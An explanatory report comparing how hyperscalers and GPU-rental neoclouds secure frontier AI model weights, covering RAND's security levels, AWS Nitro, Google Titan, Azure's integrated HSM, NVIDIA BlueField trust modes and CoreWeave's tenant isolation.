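# Whether GPU clouds can buy the security that hyperscalers build for frontier model weights

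## Who hosts frontier models and who might steal them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, when a program feeds it text, code and other data and adjusts the numbers after every batch until the outputs are good. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the best of its time, take up terabytes, and several leading developers store and run them on rented machines.

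Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest general cloud companies, are called hyperscalers. They protect their machines partly with security chips and cards that they design themselves or order to their own specification. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of AI. They protect their machines mostly with parts that anyone can buy.

### Why one copy is enough

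A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to use it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists only two other requirements, which are computing power to run the model and the architecture, or the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of computing power at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

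A thief avoids the much larger expense of developing a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The thief also escapes the developer's usage limits and monitoring, which run on the developer's own systems, and nobody can take back a leaked copy.

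Stolen weights lose value as better models appear. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that stolen training methods can be worth more than any single model, because a rival can apply them to successive generations of models. But using those methods takes data, engineers and a lot of hardware, whereas stolen weights give their holder a working model at once.

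The size of a frontier model helps the defender because copying it takes time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying that out of the data center takes almost two days at 100 megabits per second and about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, so a host that monitors or throttles outgoing traffic has some chance of noticing. The host has much less time to notice a copy made within the data center, where links between GPU servers commonly run at 400 gigabits per second and could transfer the same model in 40 seconds.

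### Where the weights sit unencrypted

Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but normally not while they are in use, because GPUs can't compute on encrypted numbers at any practical speed. A server therefore fetches the encrypted file from storage, obtains the key, decrypts the weights in the memory of its CPU (the general-purpose processor) and passes them to the GPUs, which keep them in their own memory for as long as the model runs. On an ordinary server, anyone who can read either memory, or the connection between them, can read the weights.

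Training and inference (running the finished model to answer requests) expose the weights differently. In training, hundreds or thousands of servers each hold a slice of the model and constantly exchange numbers, and the system periodically saves a full snapshot to storage so that a crash doesn't erase weeks of work. In inference, the weights no longer change, but there are more copies because every server, or small group of servers, that answers users needs a complete set.

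RAND also lists research work, internal use and installations at other organisations as places where a developer has to protect weights. Some copies may be on devices that no cloud's hardware can protect. In *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, the speaker says weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops but expects this to become less common.

### Inside one GPU server

A common GPU server has two CPUs and eight GPUs, though newer designs spread similar parts across a rack. The CPUs run the operating system and load the model, while the GPUs hold the weights and do the model's computations.

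*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes two networks that connect to each server in a GPU cluster. The front network leads to the internet. The back network is private and only joins the cluster's servers to each other, so that GPUs in different servers can work on one model.

The card that connects the server to the front network is often a DPU (data processing unit), which has its own processor, memory and operating system. It can enforce network rules outside the reach of the tenant, the customer whose work runs on the cloud's shared infrastructure. A second small computer, the BMC (baseboard management controller), sits on the server's main board. It lets the operator switch the server on and off, monitor its temperature or install new software from another building, even when the main processors are off.

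Nearly all of these parts run firmware, low-level code that is stored on the device and starts before the operating system. Wiping the server's disks does not remove it.

How much of a server the tenant controls depends on whether it rents a virtual machine or bare metal. With a virtual machine, the host (the company that operates the server) runs a hypervisor, software that divides one physical server into several apparent ones. With bare metal, the tenant gets the whole physical server, usually with full administrator rights and no hypervisor from the host.

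| Part | Virtual machine | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|
| CPU and operating system | The host runs the hypervisor; the tenant runs only the system inside its virtual machine | The tenant runs everything |
| GPUs | The host assigns them; the tenant uses them | The tenant |
| Network card or DPU | The host | The host, provided it has locked the card against the tenant's administrator rights |
| BMC | The host | The host |
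| Firmware | The host | The host in principle; a tenant with administrator rights can sometimes rewrite it |
| Front and back networks | The host | The host |
| Building, power and locks | The host or its landlord | The host or its landlord |

Bare-metal servers have no hypervisor, the layer beneath the tenant's system that can ordinarily read its memory, so the host loses its easiest route to the weights. But the tenant also gets much deeper access to the machine, which is a problem for whoever rents it next. Nanos and colleagues point out that GPU cloud tenants are often their servers' administrators, because most providers give them dedicated machines with full rights.

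Frontier developers choose this arrangement. They rent bare-metal clusters, require that no user or machine be trusted just because it is inside the network, and generally limit the host to read-only access. The host still controls the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), the network switches and physical access to the building.

### How much frontier work neoclouds host

Nanos and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and three hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon) among the companies that rent GPUs from neoclouds, under deals from the past year worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

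CoreWeave, one of the biggest neoclouds, took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 168% from a year earlier, and had $132.5 billion in signed contracts still to fulfill, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Global Data Center Hub also notes that hyperscalers pay for data centers out of operating cash, while neoclouds build with outside funding. This difference affects who can afford to design chips.

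Anthropic's cloud purchases are the best documented of any single developer's, because it published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares. Kahn reports that it had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases. Amazon, Google and Microsoft remain its three main cloud suppliers, but up to $120.5 billion goes to SpaceX for computing through 2029, on Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Up to $86 billion more goes to the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, according to Parekh's breakdown of an earlier draft of the prospectus (2026, *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*).

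Those two sums total a little over two fifths of the $475 billion. This share is rough because it compares ceilings with a minimum and mixes figures from a draft and the final filing. Anthropic also has a CoreWeave contract, which Cape Fear Advisors reports at $6.8 billion in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

SpaceX is an odd neocloud. In February 2026 it absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, along with xAI's Colossus data centers in Memphis. By November it was earning more than half its money from renting AI computing to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

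Anthropic's June terms with SpaceX covered about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by October the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side may give 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX, one of the largest hosts of frontier work, competes directly with Anthropic and presumably did not design its buildings for outside tenants. The hyperscalers also compete with Anthropic, and the prospectus warns that they may "gain insight" into its business.

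The filings give dollar amounts, so they don't show how many copies of which weights are stored where. Hosting arrangements are also changing. Anthropic has begun to lease data centers more directly, under a programme named Anthropic Direct, but Forlini notes that outside partners will still manage those sites day to day.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts protection for weights into five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that each can probably stop. The budgets below, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint from the 2024 scheme, are for a single operation.

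| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover |
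| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters a great deal for a rented machine because SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL4 adds confidential computing, hardware that isolates data from the host's software even while a processor is working on it. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, and a group has since published a first *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describing what a data center would need.

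These levels rest on judgment more than measurement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The dollar figures can also be misleading, because an intelligence agency reuses tools it has already paid for, so the next target costs it far less than the first.

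RAND's advice on whether to buy or build also changes with the security level. At SL1, RAND tells AI companies to use existing security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add vulnerabilities than remove them. At SL5, it would accept hardware only from the organisation itself or from an extremely reliable source. This advice is for developers, and a cloud with thousands of engineers is in a different position, but it gives reason to doubt that buying is always worse than building or always good enough.

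### Three attackers, and what parity means

RAND's levels describe how capable an attacker is. For a rented server, the attacker's position matters just as much, and three positions cover most cases.

**Another tenant** of the same cloud may try to get into a customer's systems by breaking out of a virtual machine, reaching across a shared network, or leaving altered firmware on a server for its next user. This attacker needs little more than an account and a means of payment. Nanos and colleagues found neoclouds that had left server management networks open to tenants.

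**The host's own staff, or a hacker who has their access,** can use the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), the switches and, if there is one, the hypervisor. To the tenant, a dishonest administrator and a hacker with a stolen administrator password look much the same.

**Someone with physical access to the machine** may be a technician, an intruder, or a person who handled the server before it reached the data center. RAND's list of physical attacks extends to armed break-ins and military takeover.

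Those who favour hyperscalers argue that a cloud that designs its own security hardware controls the layer beneath every tenant more fully than one that buys its parts can, so a developer who rents elsewhere gives up real protection. Supporters of neoclouds reply that the protections that matter are now on sale, and that a competent buyer who configures them properly is just as safe.

Both claims can be right because they concern different attackers. If a developer rents whole bare-metal servers from a neocloud, no other tenant shares them, so there is no risk of a neighbour escaping from a virtual machine, regardless of who designed the chips. A neighbour could still attack through a shared network, and the operator could still attack through the baseboard management controller (BMC). Renting whole servers gives almost no extra protection against a technician with access to the racks. RAND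 makes the general point that spending on defences against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in defences against another.

Anyone who claims "parity", meaning that a neocloud is as safe as a hyperscaler, therefore has to specify the attacker's position (outsider or insider) and capability. Two clouds that both meet SL2 may be equally safe against outside hackers without being equally safe against their own staff. A buyer can check a narrower claim, such as that a neocloud is as safe as Google against an administrator bribed by a crime syndicate.

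## Specifying what hyperscaler security hardware does

A neocloud can't buy the security cards that Amazon builds for its own servers, so it has to match them with other parts that do the same work. That work comes down to six functions:

- controlling the network and storage from hardware that the tenant can't reach
- checking firmware before it runs
- giving every machine an identity that nobody can copy
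- keeping encryption keys out of the server's main memory
- leaving administrators no way to log in to a server in use
- updating firmware across the whole fleet

AWS (Amazon Web Services), Amazon's cloud business, has published a detailed account of its own version, the Nitro System. AWS (2024) says Nitro underlies every type of server that EC2, its server rental service, has launched since the beginning of 2018.

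### From power-on to the tenant's first instruction

A Nitro server is in effect two computers in one case. The tenant's work runs on the main board, which has Intel, AMD or Amazon's own Graviton CPUs. One or more Nitro Cards sit beside it, with their own processors, memory and firmware. All traffic to the network and storage passes through these cards, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. The main card, the Nitro Controller, receives commands from the control plane, a group of AWS services that start, stop and configure customers' machines.

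When an AWS server powers on, a Nitro Security Chip holds the CPUs and the baseboard management controller (BMC) in reset so that they can't run any code while the Nitro Controller starts. The Controller first runs code fixed in its silicon, which verifies the firmware that runs next. A TPM (trusted platform module), a standard chip that stores keys and measurements, releases the keys for the rest of the startup only if nothing has changed. Otherwise the remaining data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service. This step protects the Controller, on which all later checks depend.

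The Controller then verifies the BIOS (the firmware that starts the CPUs), the BMC's firmware and everything else on the board before it lets the CPUs and the BMC start. If an earlier tenant or someone in the supply chain has altered the firmware, the server should fail this check before the altered code can run. But genuine firmware with a security flaw will still pass.

If the tenant has rented a virtual machine, the Controller next loads a signed copy of the Nitro Hypervisor onto the main board. The hypervisor has no command line, networking software or general file system, so an attacker who broke into it from a virtual machine would find few tools and no direct way onto AWS's network.

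A bare-metal server has no hypervisor to guard the firmware against a tenant with full administrator rights, so the Security Chip does this instead. It intercepts every attempt to write to the board's firmware storage and blocks updates from the main CPUs.

The server now needs the tenant's data. In AWS's *Putting the pieces together*, the example is an encrypted network disk that a customer attaches to a running machine, and a startup disk presumably works in much the same way:

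1. The control plane sends an encrypted copy of the disk's key to AWS's key management service (KMS), together with the public key that identifies one particular server.
2. KMS checks that the customer has recently authorised the request, and decrypts the disk's key.
3. KMS encrypts the key again so that only the Nitro Card in that server can open it.
4. The card decrypts the key and keeps it in its own temporary memory for as long as the disk is attached.

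Someone who steals the stored disk, intercepts these messages, or redirects the key to a different server gets nothing readable. The card then presents the disk to the main board as an ordinary drive, and the CPU loads the tenant's operating system and runs the tenant's first instruction.

The cards protect a model's weights only as they enter and leave the server. Once the model is running, its weights are unencrypted in memory, as on an ordinary server, and are safe only if nobody except the tenant can run code on the server or access its hardware.

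AWS says that none of its staff, however senior, can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory. For maintenance, they can use a limited set of commands that AWS authenticates and logs, none of which returns customer data. This makes rare faults harder to diagnose, because engineers can't examine the affected server and have to reproduce the problem with the customer on separate debugging hardware.

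The cards also make a break-in easier to notice. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that a Nitro Controller never opens a connection to the control plane. It waits for commands and sends even routine measurements only when the control plane requests them. Any attempt by a Controller to contact the control plane therefore points to a bug or an intruder and sets off an alarm.

### What the chips contribute and what people contribute

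Much of this security comes from AWS's software and working practices rather than from the chips. A Nitro Card's silicon doesn't rule out administrator logins. AWS's engineers wrote software that has no login, and the hardware enforces this by running only software AWS has signed. A neocloud could buy a card with equally good boot checks, but install an ordinary operating system on it and give a dozen employees the password.

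What AWS signs therefore matters as much as the signature check. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, every change needs approval from at least one other team member and from a veteran EC2 engineer, and must pass automated tests that nobody can skip. Only the automated build system can access the signing key, and it logs each use. AWS then rolls out new firmware in waves, location by location, and the system automatically reverses an update if servers start to malfunction. AWS can replace the software on the cards and the running hypervisor without stopping customers' machines, so it doesn't need to wait for a convenient time to apply a security fix.

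A buyer can use the table below as a specification. The tests in the second column don't depend on who designed the chips.

| Function | What a matching cloud should be able to demonstrate | What hardware supplies | What software, staff and process supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and storage control | A tenant with full administrator rights can't change the rules that confine it | A card with its own processor and memory | Correct rules, and secure software on the card |
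| Verified boot | Altered firmware never runs, and the tenant can't rewrite firmware | Fixed startup code, control of the reset pins, a block on firmware writes | An up-to-date list of approved firmware; removal of servers that fail |
| Device identity | Each server can prove which registered machine it is | A private key that never leaves the chip | A trustworthy register of the matching public keys |
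| Key storage | Disk and network keys never enter the server's main memory | Protected memory and encryption circuits on the card | A key service that checks the customer's authorisation |
| No administrator login | Nobody on the staff can open a command line on a server in use | Refusal to run unsigned software | Software without a login; separate machines for debugging |
| Fleet-wide updates | A fix reaches every server promptly, and the flawed version can't return | Signature and version checks | Review by several people, staged rollout, engineers who can write and test the fix |

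The last column is harder to buy. A neocloud can order thousands of cards, but it would need years to assemble a team that writes and reviews firmware and repairs it within days. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) reports that Microsoft employs 34,000 dedicated security engineers. Few of them can be working on server firmware, but even a small fraction would be a large team for a neocloud.

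### What Google and Microsoft do differently

Google's Titan is a small security chip that sits between a processor and the memory that holds the processor's startup firmware. Like the Nitro Controller, it keeps the processor in reset until it has verified that firmware.

Google has published more than Amazon about how a machine gets its identity. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes a process that takes place in a closed, unstaffed room at an outside assembly plant. Each new chip generates a secret and burns it permanently into its own circuits. A second Titan chip then signs the new chip's public key for Google's register without learning the secret. When a server joins the network, Google looks up its chip in the register. Titan firmware also carries a security version number, so Google can tell which servers still run a flawed version, even when the flaw is in Titan itself.

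Titanium is Google's name for the wider architecture, which includes Titan, processors that encrypt network and storage traffic, and motherboards that Google designs. *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, last updated in September 2024, addresses attackers with physical access to the rack more explicitly than Amazon's published design does. It covers technicians who tap a cable, plug in a malicious device, or freeze a memory module to preserve its contents while they carry it out of the building. Google's boards leave out the debugging ports and spare connectors that such attacks need, and memory encryption makes the frozen module useless. Before a bare-metal machine passes from one customer to the next, Google restarts the whole machine and confirms that all its firmware still matches what Google expects.

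Microsoft's Azure Boost moves the control plane's work onto a separate controller, much as Nitro does. Microsoft's own BMC design, Hydra, has a built-in root of trust (the component on which all later checks depend) and protects every management connection.

The Azure Integrated HSM is more unusual. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores encryption keys and uses them internally, so they never have to leave it. Clouds normally run a central group of these devices, which servers contact over the network, but in 2025 Microsoft began putting its own HSM chip in every new server.

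A chip that never releases its keys is a strong defence against an attacker who wants to steal a signing key and impersonate its owner. It protects model weights less well, because an attacker who can read the weights in memory doesn't need the key.

### What outsiders have checked

Nearly everything above comes from the companies that built the hardware. The main independent evidence on Nitro is a review by NCC Group, a British security firm that AWS hired in late 2022. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German edition of the firm's report, assesses seven claims. Four are that AWS employees can't log in to the servers, read encrypted storage or read encrypted network traffic, and that administrative commands can't reach customer content. The other three are that every administrative command requires authorisation, that AWS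 logs every use of these commands, and that servers run only tested and signed software.

Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's design fully supports all seven, and found no other way for AWS staff to get into the servers. They also noted that AWS limits how many machines one administrator's permissions can affect, which would contain the damage from a stolen account.

The review was narrower than this result suggests. Redford and Kuan worked mainly from design documents and interviews with Nitro's senior engineers, including the lead developer. They read the internal documents on an AWS system, and AWS had blacked out parts of one. They did no hands-on testing and didn't examine in detail how AWS had built any component. The review also excluded the hypervisor, the cards and their software, most of the control plane and the physical security of the buildings. NCC Group explicitly doesn't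 vouch that what AWS told it was accurate or that the finished system matches the design.

Redford and Kuan also argue from incentives that AWS has no business reason to let employees see customer data and good reasons to prevent it. That is plausible for the company, but an employee bribed by a crime syndicate has different incentives.

AWS describes the result more broadly. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, told a conference that the review "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". The review is good evidence that AWS designed Nitro to keep its administrators out, but weak evidence that the cards contain no exploitable bugs. It provides no evidence about whether Nitro resists someone with physical access.

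In June 2026 AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine, which addresses part of this gap. The engine is a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. AWS has proved mathematically that the engine's code isolates virtual machines from one another, in a proof that Wilson puts at 330,000 lines. Such a proof covers every possible sequence of events within its scope, which testing cannot do. According to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proof so far covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly. AWS offers the engine only on servers with its Graviton5 processors, so GPU servers with Intel or AMD processors don't benefit. Bare-metal servers don't benefit either, because they have no hypervisor. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

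Outside evidence on Google and Microsoft is less complete. Google hired NCC Group in 2024 for a 10-person-day design review of how one of its encrypted storage products protects its keys. Microsoft has published the Integrated HSM's firmware along with an outside audit, so anyone can inspect the code, which Redford and Kuan did not do for Nitro. However, the firmware and audit cover only one chip in the server.

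### How much of the hardware is custom

Hyperscalers design only part of their custom hardware. Amazon comes closest to designing all of it. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought in 2015, designs the processors on the Nitro Cards from scratch. But the Controller relies on a TPM, a standard type of part, and many of the CPUs come from Intel and AMD. Intel has also agreed to make a customised Xeon 6 processor for AWS, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Ignite 2024*.

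Google and Intel jointly developed the E2000, a chip that takes over network processing and encryption in Google's C3 servers. Data Center Dynamics reports that Intel is free to sell it to other customers. Google also rents out X4 machines, which another manufacturer designed. It routes their management traffic through its own processors so that it doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's login and network security. A neocloud that buys all its servers could use the same approach.

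Microsoft acquired much of its expertise by buying Fungible. Neowin's *Microsoft expands its custom silicon portfolio with an in-house security chip* reports that Microsoft's first in-house DPU grew out of that purchase. Microsoft and Google founded Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for chips, with AMD and NVIDIA, so the design is also available to their suppliers and competitors.

The hardware of hyperscalers and GPU clouds overlaps most in the GPUs, where the weights are. AWS's G7e servers use NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, and its P6 servers use the B300, according to NVIDIA's *Accelerate Innovation in the Cloud*. CoreWeave also rents out the RTX PRO 6000. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *CoreWeave* that the company uses NVIDIA's BlueField cards for the isolation that Nitro and Azure Boost provide. A flaw in the shared GPUs or their firmware affects both clouds, and both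 have to wait for NVIDIA to fix it.

A Nitro Card has no control over what happens inside a GPU, so Amazon needs NVIDIA's encryption to protect customers' weights there. When Amazon announced servers with Blackwell GPUs in 2024, it proposed to protect the weights by linking Nitro, its network encryption and its key service to the encryption built into NVIDIA's chips.

Google and Amazon design their own AI processors, the TPU and Trainium, so each company can decide how its chip starts, which firmware it accepts and how it encrypts its connections. Annapurna Labs designs both Trainium and the Nitro Cards, and can design them to work together. Google checks TPU firmware as part of Titanium, and says that some of its machine-learning systems use its own encryption methods for data in transit. For a developer whose model runs on these chips, the hyperscaler has an advantage because it can fix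 a flaw anywhere in the server without waiting for a supplier. In servers with NVIDIA GPUs, it still has to wait for NVIDIA to fix flaws in the GPU itself.

### Trusting the operator

The same control has a drawback for the customer, who has to trust one company to design the chips, write and sign the firmware, run the servers and manage the keys. Signature checks on a Nitro server only keep out software that AWS hasn't approved. Someone who corrupted the signing process, or a government that compelled AWS to sign a malicious update, could use the same trusted route as an ordinary security fix.

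A single dishonest administrator would struggle to do this. Nitro has no login, and an altered update would have to get past several reviewers and the automated checks. Nitro is therefore strongest against the lone insider RAND includes at SL3, assuming AWS has built what it describes. It protects much less against engineers working together or against the company itself. Security specialists disagree about how seriously to take hyperscaler staff as attackers.

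Trail of Bits, an outside security firm, points to the same dependence in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024). Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that AWS offers for especially sensitive data. Trail of Bits treats the hypervisor beneath them as trusted, meaning that the customer has to assume it is neither faulty nor malicious. An enclave can produce an attestation, a signed report of which software it is running, but AWS's own system signs it. A customer can use the report to check its own staff or software, but not to determine whether AWS is honest.

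The companies' terminology can hide this difference. AWS describes Nitro as confidential computing that is "always on". Google and Microsoft use the term for trusted execution environments (TEEs), in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that even a malicious hypervisor shouldn't be able to read it. Nitro alone probably doesn't meet RAND's SL4 requirement of isolation from the host's software, because the hypervisor is part of that software. A buyer who compares clouds by whether they offer "confidential computing" could assume that an AWS server has a TEE when it doesn't.

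Wilson acknowledges in the talk that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust", and lists the ban on operator access in AWS's service terms as a layer of enforcement alongside the hardware and software. The ban gives AWS a strong contractual reason to prevent such access, but a developer can't use the contract to recover stolen weights.

Parts from several companies can reduce this dependence. In June 2026 Google began to host part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices. Apple promises that even the service's operator can't see those requests. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes a system that combines Google's Titan chips with memory protection from Intel's CPUs and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Apple and Google also built open-source software for the host, so that outsiders can inspect it. Google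 already had its own root of trust and rules against staff access, but still used Intel's and NVIDIA's protections to meet Apple's requirements. Neoclouds can also buy processors with those protections.

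## Isolating tenants with purchased network processors

NVIDIA's BlueField, a DPU with an Arm processor that runs Linux, is the closest product to a Nitro Card that a neocloud can buy. BlueField-3 went on general sale in early 2023. Nanos and colleagues note that NVIDIA's reference design for GPU clusters practically requires it on the front-end network, so a neocloud that follows the design already owns the hardware. Whether the card isolates tenants depends on its settings and on the software the neocloud runs on it.

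### One packet and one storage request

When a server starts, the card blocks its network traffic until software on the card has loaded a first set of rules, according to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*. Those first rules are factory defaults that let traffic through, so the operator still has to load the rules that separate its tenants. A packet from the tenant's server then takes this route:

1. The tenant's operating system passes the packet to what looks like an ordinary network card.
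2. If the packet starts a new connection, it goes to the card's Arm processor. A virtual switch (software that does the work of a network switch) compares it with the operator's rules and drops it if the tenant may not contact that address.
3. If the rules allow the connection, the virtual switch writes a matching rule into the card's switching circuits. Later packets go through those circuits at full speed and skip the processor.
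4. The card puts the packet inside a second packet, labelled with the number of the tenant's private network, and sends it out.
5. The card in the receiving server removes the outer packet and delivers the contents only within the same private network.

The last two steps use VXLAN. A tenant with full administrator rights can forge anything in the inner packet but not the label, which the card adds after the packet has left the tenant's control.

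Storage can work in a similar way. NVIDIA's SNAP software, which runs on the card, makes networked storage look like a drive inside the server, much as Nitro does. When the tenant's operating system requests data from this apparent drive, SNAP receives the request and can apply any rule to it before sending it on to the real storage system, according to NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation*. The tenant needs no login or network route to the storage system, so it has few ways to attack it. In the bare-metal setup in NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and SNAP*, even the server's startup disk comes through the card.

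SNAP only helps with storage that looks like a drive. If the weights are in object storage, which software reaches over the network by requesting named files, the card can only allow or block the tenant's connection to the service, and the service has to check each request. The card also doesn't come with a key service like AWS's, so the neocloud has to build or buy one.

### Whom the card trusts

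NVIDIA's documents use "host" for the server itself, not for the company that operates it. A "host-trusted" card therefore trusts whoever has administrator rights on the server. BlueField has three settings:

| Mode | The card's own processor | What the server's administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | Not in use | Use the card as an ordinary network adapter; no separate computer enforces any rules |
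| DPU mode, host-trusted | In use | Install firmware on the card, change its mode, and reach its processor through a private link |
| DPU mode, zero-trust | In use | Use the network, but not manage the card |

The DPU versions of BlueField ship in host-trusted mode. This suits a company that runs its own data center, because the server's administrator works for the company and needs to set up the card. In a bare-metal cloud, the administrator is usually the tenant. Nanos and colleagues point out that under NVIDIA's default, the trusted party is then the one the cloud is trying to confine.

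Zero-trust mode can close the private link and restrict firmware installation from the server. It can also hide diagnostic data and stop the server from taking ownership of the card's network port. The operator instead manages the card through its own processor or BMC, and the server's administrator can't turn the mode off.

NVIDIA lets operators apply these restrictions one at a time, so a cloud can truthfully say it uses zero-trust mode while one of them is missing. A developer choosing a cloud needs to know which ones are on. Changing the mode also requires a reset, and NVIDIA recommends turning the power off and on again. Operators can do this easily before a tenant arrives, but it would disrupt a training run already in progress.

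In August 2026 Nanos and colleagues reported finding at least one server on which a tenant could see the private link to the card. They checked only a handful of providers, so the finding proves that commercial clouds make this mistake but is almost no evidence of how often. They checked for the link's presence and did not report using it to take over a card.

A tenant who can reach the card's processor may be able to change the rules that confine that tenant. Any changes to the card can also outlast the tenancy, because the card keeps its firmware and operating system in its own storage, which a cloud doesn't clear when it wipes a server's disks and reinstalls its software. The next tenant's traffic would then pass through the altered card. If that tenant's own software encrypts the weights in transit, the card handles only encrypted data, but if the card does the decryption, the weights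 are exposed to it. Nanos and colleagues advise clouds to close the link to the card's processor and to reinstall the card's software and firmware between tenants.

### CoreWeave's software on NVIDIA's cards

CoreWeave bought its network processors and wrote its own control software for them. Its bare-metal servers have no hypervisor, so the network processors have to isolate tenants.

The software, Nimbus, runs partly on each card and partly in a central management cluster. When a customer requests a private network, Nimbus creates its rules directly on the cards. CoreWeave says Nimbus also confirms that each server has joined the right customer's cluster and networks, and that the server's card runs the correct firmware. The rack switches only forward packets, so CoreWeave can move a server to a new customer without reconfiguring the switches.

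CoreWeave also restricts the BMC, which would otherwise give a tenant a way around the card. According to Nanos and colleagues, who reviewed the company, it has disabled both connections through which a server's operating system could reach its own BMC. The BMCs can communicate with CoreWeave's control systems but not with one another, so an intruder who took over one couldn't move directly to the next. Very large customers can still reach the BMCs of their own servers through an intermediate machine, while a rule on the card blocks them from reaching any others. This access lets a developer monitor its own hardware, but it makes a mistake in the card's rules more serious.

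CoreWeave avoids putting two customers on the same server, and restarts each server from a clean image before the next customer gets it. This restart doesn't by itself erase the server's drives. CoreWeave's *Node lifecycle* describes the servers as having no local data storage, but Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave's object storage keeps a cache on fast drives inside every GPU server. CoreWeave presumably means that a server doesn't locally store anything it needs to restart. The cache could still contain model weights, so a developer should find out how and when CoreWeave erases it.

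CoreWeave's staff can still log in to its systems. Privileged access goes through Teleport, an access-control product, with the customer's approval and a record of every keystroke. These controls discourage abuse and help investigators afterwards, but they are weaker than Nitro's design, which has no login for staff.

Nanos and colleagues rate CoreWeave as the only neocloud with "a hyperscaler mentality" about security. They test clusters from the customer's side and learn about the rest largely from interviews, so their rating doesn't rest on an inspection of the cards. CoreWeave's *Powering the Future of Innovation* describes BlueField cards in every server, but on a security page updated in September 2026, CoreWeave promises the separation only "on supported Nodes". A contract can settle which servers have the separation by listing them.

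### Providers that use virtual machines

Nebius and Crusoe also rent out whole GPU servers, but run each customer's system inside a virtual machine. According to Nanos and colleagues, the two companies do this because virtual machines are quicker to start and replace, make storage easier to manage, and help isolate the network.

A virtual machine also makes NVIDIA's default less dangerous. The tenant administers the virtual machine, not the server, so the hypervisor separates the tenant from the card. But a tenant who breaks out of the virtual machine gains the server's rights, including the host's access to a host-trusted card, so zero-trust mode is still worth having as a second barrier.

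Running a frontier developer's workload in a virtual machine reopens a route to the weights in memory through the cloud's hypervisor. Bare metal with a locked card protects better against the cloud's staff, but a badly configured card does less harm when tenants run in virtual machines. Nanos and colleagues consider virtual machines safer than containers (packages of software that share one operating system) but too weak to be the only barrier between tenants on the same hardware.

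### NVIDIA's free control software

Few neoclouds could write their own Nimbus, but NVIDIA now gives away the NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), which does much of the same work. NVIDIA's *What is NICo?* describes how NICo installs the card's operating system and firmware, sets each tenant's network rules and prepares servers for reuse. A program on each card checks for new instructions every 30 seconds.

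Unlike the card's default settings, NICo treats every server as untrustworthy. When a tenant leaves, it erases the drives, checks that the server is set to overwrite its memory, resets the InfiniBand adapters and checks the firmware again. NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities* also lists GPU memory, which held the weights, among the things NICo erases.

Some of these protections depend on the server's manufacturer. NICo clears the server's TPM chip only where the management interface supports it, and NVIDIA places a similar condition on blocking a tenant's access to the BMC. NVIDIA's *Overview* lists dozens of compatible servers but warns that NVIDIA has tested them only in limited scenarios.

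NICo also handles updates less smoothly than Nitro. It can apply some fixes to the card's operating system while a tenant is using the server, but it schedules automatic firmware updates only for servers without a tenant. A frontier developer may keep the same servers for a year or more, so the cloud provider could have to negotiate downtime to install an urgent fix.

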